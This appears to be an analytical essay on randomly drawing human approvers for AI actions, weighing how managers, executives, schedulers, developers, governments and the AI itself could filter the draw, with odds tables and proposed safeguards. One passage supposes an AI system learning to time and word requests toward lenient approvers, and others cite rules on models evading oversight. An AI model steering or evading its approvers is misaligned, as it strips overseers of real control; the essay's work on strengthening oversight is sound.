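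## Who could strike or filter randomly drawn approvers of AI actions

In Gujarat, random assignment stopped factories from picking their own auditors. A company could use a similar draw to supervise an AI system. When the system proposed a consequential action, a computer would draw an approver at random from a pool of people, and the system could act only if the approver consented.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to look for fraud, and the system proposes closing 4,000 customers' accounts. The bank has trained 100 employees from different departments as approvers. A computer draws one of them, who reads the evidence and approves or rejects the closures. The head of the fraud department has a target to meet and wants the closures approved.

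A company could have randomly drawn people approve only a small share of AI actions. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may work too fast for people to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can cost so much that the agent is no longer worth using, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each action in a long task "impossible by construction". But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who only review an agent's outputs will miss some errors, and that some actions are irreversible, so someone has to judge them while the system is running.

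No law or company policy seems to require a random draw of approvers for AI actions, or even a rotation, and nobody seems to have proposed a random draw in detail. So nobody can have documented a party filtering one. But some parties already hold the powers they would need to filter such a draw, and there is evidence of how people have used similar powers over jurors and arbitrators.

### Who picks overseers now

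Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system (the deployer) assigns people to oversee it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants. The bank's system would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

The overseers must have the necessary skills, training and authority, though *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about what this means in practice. Under Article 14, they should be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its outputs correctly, according to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025). Neither rule requires the deployer to choose overseers at random or from outside the organisation. For remote biometric identification, two people must usually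 confirm a match separately, but the deployer picks both. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

The new American rules mostly concern outside auditors and evaluators, who assess a company's safety practices and do not approve individual actions. But these rules also leave the choice of overseer largely to the company.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July.

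Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses the auditor, and nothing in the audit section stops it from dropping one whose report it disliked. The report does not have to list auditors the developer rejected. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the auditors check developers against the developers' own safety frameworks. It also reports that New York dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

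California's governor signed two bills on AI audits in September 2026. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The June version of AB 1405, as summarised by CalMatters, bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it and lets the state remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules. The registry limits who can be an auditor, but companies apparently still choose their auditors from it.

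The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves even more to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor, and each company chooses the board committee that will receive the auditor's reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around February 2027, so the policy could still change.

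Anthropic and OpenAI have also each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. It also reported that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

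OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the evaluators credible but thinks the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

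The terms also give OpenAI some control over whom the evaluators talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

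### The parties and their powers

At the bank, at least seven parties could influence who approves an action or what the approver knows. The table matches their powers with those in jury selection. It is based on how such a system would probably work, not on observed cases.

| Party | Closest jury power | Would its use leave a record? | Who could object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager who wants the action | Strike, redraw | Only if the system logs replacements and withdrawn requests | Compliance staff, if they see the log |
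| Executives who define the pool | List | Yes, in an internal policy, though perhaps without reasons | The board or a regulator |
| Staff or software that schedules requests | Excusal, redraw | Only if the log includes who was available and which requests never reached a person | Almost nobody outside the scheduling team |
| AI developer | Information | Yes, in design documents and software versions | The bank, as its customer |
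| Government | List, strike | Yes for a published rule, perhaps not for a security check | The courts, if someone affected finds out |
| Approvers who excuse themselves | Excusal | Only if the system logs who declined | Whoever runs the pool |
| The AI system | Redraw, information | Only if something outside the system records its actions | Nobody, unless a person examines that record |

The head of the fraud department has the strongest motive to strike or filter approvers. He could in effect strike one by asking for a replacement on the ground that the first is too busy or does not understand fraud. If the rules let him resubmit a refused request, the computer will draw someone new. This resembles the Texas jury shuffle, except that he already knows the first approver's answer.

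When a manager can resubmit a request, that knowledge makes a redraw more powerful than a lawyer's strike, which relies on a guess about how a juror will vote.

### What five refusals do to the odds

Suppose 20 percent of the approvers would approve this action and the rest would refuse. With a single draw, the manager has a 20 percent chance of approval. If he can have a new approver drawn after each of the first five refusals, up to six people will see the request. The chance that all six would refuse is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26 percent, so his chance of approval rises to 74 percent.

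If the bank draws three approvers and requires a majority, he has a 10 percent chance of approval. If he can replace up to five people who refuse, he can draw up to eight people and needs only two to be lenient, so his chance rises to 50 percent. If each refusal instead sends the request to three new people, up to five times, his chance is 48 percent.

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of refusals. It assumes a large pool, but the results for 100 approvers are similar.

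| Refusals the manager can get past | One approver | Majority of three | All three must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 3% |
| 2 | 49% | 26% | 6% |
| 5 | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 77% | 50% |

Adding approvers helps, but allowing many redraws can cancel the benefit. The manager is about as likely to get three unanimous approvals with ten refusals allowed as one approval with two allowed.

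In jury selection, both sides usually have strikes, but nobody at the bank has any to use against lenient approvers.

These odds assume that each approver decides without knowing about earlier refusals. If the sixth person learns that five colleagues have refused, she will probably look harder at the request. Whoever decides whether to show her those refusals can therefore influence the outcome without removing anyone.

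### Executives, schedulers and developers

Executives could change the odds before any draw. Suppose they require approvers to have experience in fraud work, which removes 50 of the 80 strict approvers but none of the 20 lenient ones. A random draw from the remaining 50 people then picks a lenient approver 40 percent of the time. The requirement might be reasonable, and the executives might not know it had this effect.

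There is good evidence that organisations have the power to filter approvers, since the EU Act has the deployer assign its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also leaves deployers to select the kinds of oversight that suit their work. It is only an inference that organisations would use this power to get lenient approvers, based on the fact that the people who control a pool often also want the actions to go ahead.

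Executives can also decide which actions need approval. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, which is sensible if the measure of reliability is sound. But if the bank treats a high approval rate as evidence of reliability, a manager who gets past many refusals will make the system look safer than it is, and the bank may then stop requiring approval.

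Scheduling can have a similar effect. Suppose only ten of the bank's approvers work at night, and five of them are lenient. A request sent at night has a 50 percent chance of approval, even though the computer draws fairly from everyone on duty. This can happen without anyone planning it. If lenient approvers answer sooner because they read less, software that favours quick replies will send them more requests.

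Software may also decide whether a person sees the request. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an uncertain agent can request human input, but the request goes to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents and decides whether to pass the request to a person. A company can also list actions that always need review, and a separate part of the software enforces that list. If the bank lists account closures, the orchestrator should not be able to skip the approver. Otherwise, the orchestrator may not pass the request on, and no approver would be drawn, however fair the method of drawing one.

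The firm that built the AI system would usually have no say in who is drawn, but it may design the screen the approver reads. The *Singapore Consensus* asks agent developers to build the interfaces through which people oversee agents. An approver who first reads the system's conclusion that all 4,000 accounts are fraudulent may answer differently from one who starts with the evidence. Similarly, the prosecutors' choice of script in *Miller-El* affected panel members' answers.

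Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. The doctors were experts, so training approvers may not be enough to prevent the problem. This power can produce the same verdict as a filter, though it is not strictly one because it does not change who decides.

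### The government, the approvers and the AI system

A government could set the qualifications for approvers, as legislatures do for jurors. It could also remove individuals through licensing or security checks. California's registry gives the state a similar power over auditors, although the June version of the bill ties removal to violations that the state can investigate. A security check could be much harder to contest if the state keeps its reasons secret. The Crown's one-sided power to vet jurors and stand them by has the same problem.

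The risk is greatest when the government wants the action. Suppose a benefits agency's AI system proposes stopping payments to thousands of people. The agency could define the pool of approvers and also have an interest in the decision. Those people could object in court, but they would first need to learn how the agency had chosen the approver.

Some approvers would also filter themselves out. If half of the bank's 80 strict approvers decline when drawn, and none of the lenient ones do, the share of lenient people among those willing to serve rises from 20 to 33 percent. Strict approvers might decline more often because refusing an action means an awkward conversation with a manager, or because careful people take longer and have less time to spare. But lenient approvers might instead be the ones who decline more often, since they may care less about the job.

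Nobody has measured excusals among AI approvers, though they are well documented among jurors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) explains part of this gap by noting that most empirical research on oversight uses controlled studies of rather artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

An AI system that decides when to make a request or how to describe it could influence the draw, even without intending to. If its developers reward it for finishing tasks, training may favour whatever timing and wording most often lead to approval. A system that makes hundreds of requests could find such a pattern without anyone at the bank noticing. This argument is based on training incentives, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI system steering requests towards lenient approvers.

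Lawmakers and developers take the general problem of models evading oversight seriously. Illinois requires large developers' safety frameworks to address the risk that a model circumvents oversight when the developer uses it internally. Developers must also report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Apollo will assess whether models at OpenAI could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and none is known to involve the choice of an approver.

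### Where approvers differ from jurors

A defendant can object when a prosecutor removes a juror, but the 4,000 bank customers don't know that anyone has proposed closing their accounts, so they can't ask why the first approver never answered. The bank could appoint someone to argue against the action and give that person the right to object when an approver is replaced. This would cost money, and an employee in that role might be reluctant to oppose what the bank wants.

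Unlike most jurors, approvers would also decide many requests. Suppose the bank has 50 requests a week for its pool of 100. After ten weeks, each approver will have decided about five. If strict approvers approve 20 percent of requests and lenient ones approve 80 percent, a manager who labels people by the majority of their five answers will be correct about 94 percent of the time. The manager would be like a brokerage firm that knows the arbitrators' past awards.

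A juror's employer usually has no stake in the verdict, but the bank controls its approvers' pay and promotion. An approver who expects to work for the head of the fraud department next year has a reason to approve the actions he wants, so he doesn't need to strike her from the panel. Paying auditors centrally in Gujarat dealt with the same problem. The bank could have a separate office set approvers' pay and assess their work, though that office would still answer to the bank's executives.

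The new laws give such an approver little protection. Illinois protects whistleblowers who work for a frontier developer and handle the risk of critical safety incidents. An approver at a developer might qualify, but one at a bank that uses the developer's model would not. California's bill protects employees of registered auditors from retaliation by the auditor.

Companies also have a much better reason to exclude people than most lawyers do. Courts want jurors to bring ordinary judgement to a case, and the lawyers and witnesses explain anything technical. An approver may have only a few minutes to decide and only the information on a screen. If an AI system proposed changing the settings of a power station, a random employee from the accounts department could not judge whether that was safe.

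This need for competence shrinks the pool, sometimes so much that a random draw achieves little. If only four people understand the power station, its manager probably knows what each of them thinks, and two of them may work for him. The need for competence also gives an honest-sounding reason for almost any removal, because there is nearly always something an approver does not know.

### How the safeguards would hold up

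One safeguard is to let someone other than the manager decide whether to replace an approver. The manager would have to give a reason, such as a conflict of interest, and the other person could refuse the replacement, as a judge can refuse a challenge for cause. The bank could also list reasons that it presumes invalid, as Washington State does for jurors. That list should include an approver's past refusal of a similar request.

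*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which three layers of staff oversee an AI system that assesses job applicants. The first checks individual decisions, the second monitors the whole system, and the third checks its compliance with the rules. The layers report to one another, and the second and third can stop the system. The compliance layer could rule on the manager's requests for another approver. But a colleague who sees the manager every week may be reluctant to call his reason a pretext, much as judges are with prosecutors they know. An outsider would be more independent but slower, and couldn't help with an urgent request at night.

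This safeguard works only against open removals. It does not prevent executives from narrowing the pool beforehand or control when the software sends a request.

A log would help expose filtering by more of the parties. It would need to record every request the AI system made or the orchestrator blocked, who was available at the time, whom the computer drew, and who declined. The bank could also number the pool in advance and use a random number it does not control, so that an outsider could repeat the draw and get the same name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that reviewing an agent's overall performance requires a record of its actions, not just its predictions. The AI system should not be able to edit that record.

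A log prevents nothing unless someone outside the fraud department reads it regularly and can stop an action. Prosecutors kept written lists in Timothy Foster's case, but his lawyers did not see them for many years. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo may not be able to publish it, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. A bank could similarly let its reviewers publish how often managers had approvers replaced, even if it kept the details of the actions secret.

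Banning redraws is the simplest way to stop the manager from drawing new approvers until one says yes. A refusal would then be final unless the request changed significantly, and someone other than the manager would have to decide whether it had. If an approver was ill, the request would go to the next name on a list drawn in advance. The ban brings the manager's chance of approval back down from 74 to 20 percent.

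However, one overcautious approver could block an action that most of the pool would support. The bank could instead allow one appeal to three newly drawn approvers, whose decision would be final. The table compares the rules as applied to a doubtful action, which 20 percent of the pool would approve, and a sound one, which 80 percent would.

| Rule after a refusal | Doubtful action approved | Sound action approved |
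| --- | --- | --- |
| No second chance | 20% | 80% |
| One appeal, all three must agree | 21% | 90% |
| One appeal, majority of three | 28% | 98% |
| Up to five redraws of one approver | 74% | Over 99.9% |

An appeal to a majority of three looks like a good compromise. It lets nearly all the sound actions through and raises the doubtful action's chance of approval by only eight percentage points. The calculation assumes that approvers judge independently and that the share of them who support an action is a fair guide to whether it is sound. If they all read the same misleading screen, most of the pool may support a bad action, and no rule about redraws will help.

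The bank could also compare the approvers whom managers removed with those who stayed, much as courts compare struck and seated jurors. Suppose it divides the pool into a stricter half and a more lenient half, based on past decisions. If a manager has had four people replaced and three came from the stricter half, this could easily be chance, because random removals would include at least three from that half about 31 percent of the time. If he has had 40 replaced and 30 came from the stricter half, the probability of 30 or more coming from that half by chance is about 1 in 900.

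The bank would find a pattern much faster than Curtis Flowers's lawyers could, because the same managers would make requests every week. But a manager could answer that the people he removed were less competent, and he might be right. The bank can test this by giving approvers practice requests that contain errors and counting how many they catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* proposes similar studies to test whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene when they should. If the removed approvers caught as many errors as those who stayed, the manager's explanation would look weak.

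These comparisons require keeping each approver's record, which a manager would want to see before asking for a replacement. The bank should give the records only to the people who check for filtering. Approvers may also become more lenient or stricter if they think someone will hold their totals against them.

Executives' control of the pool is the hardest power to check, because the people they exclude never enter the draw and so never have to be removed from it. The bank could give a sample of excluded employees the same practice requests and real past cases as the approvers. If the excluded employees caught as many errors but approved fewer of the past cases, the entry requirements would be selecting for leniency rather than competence. The executives would have to agree to this test or a regulator would have to order it, and none of the American audit rules or pledges appears to require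 anything like it.
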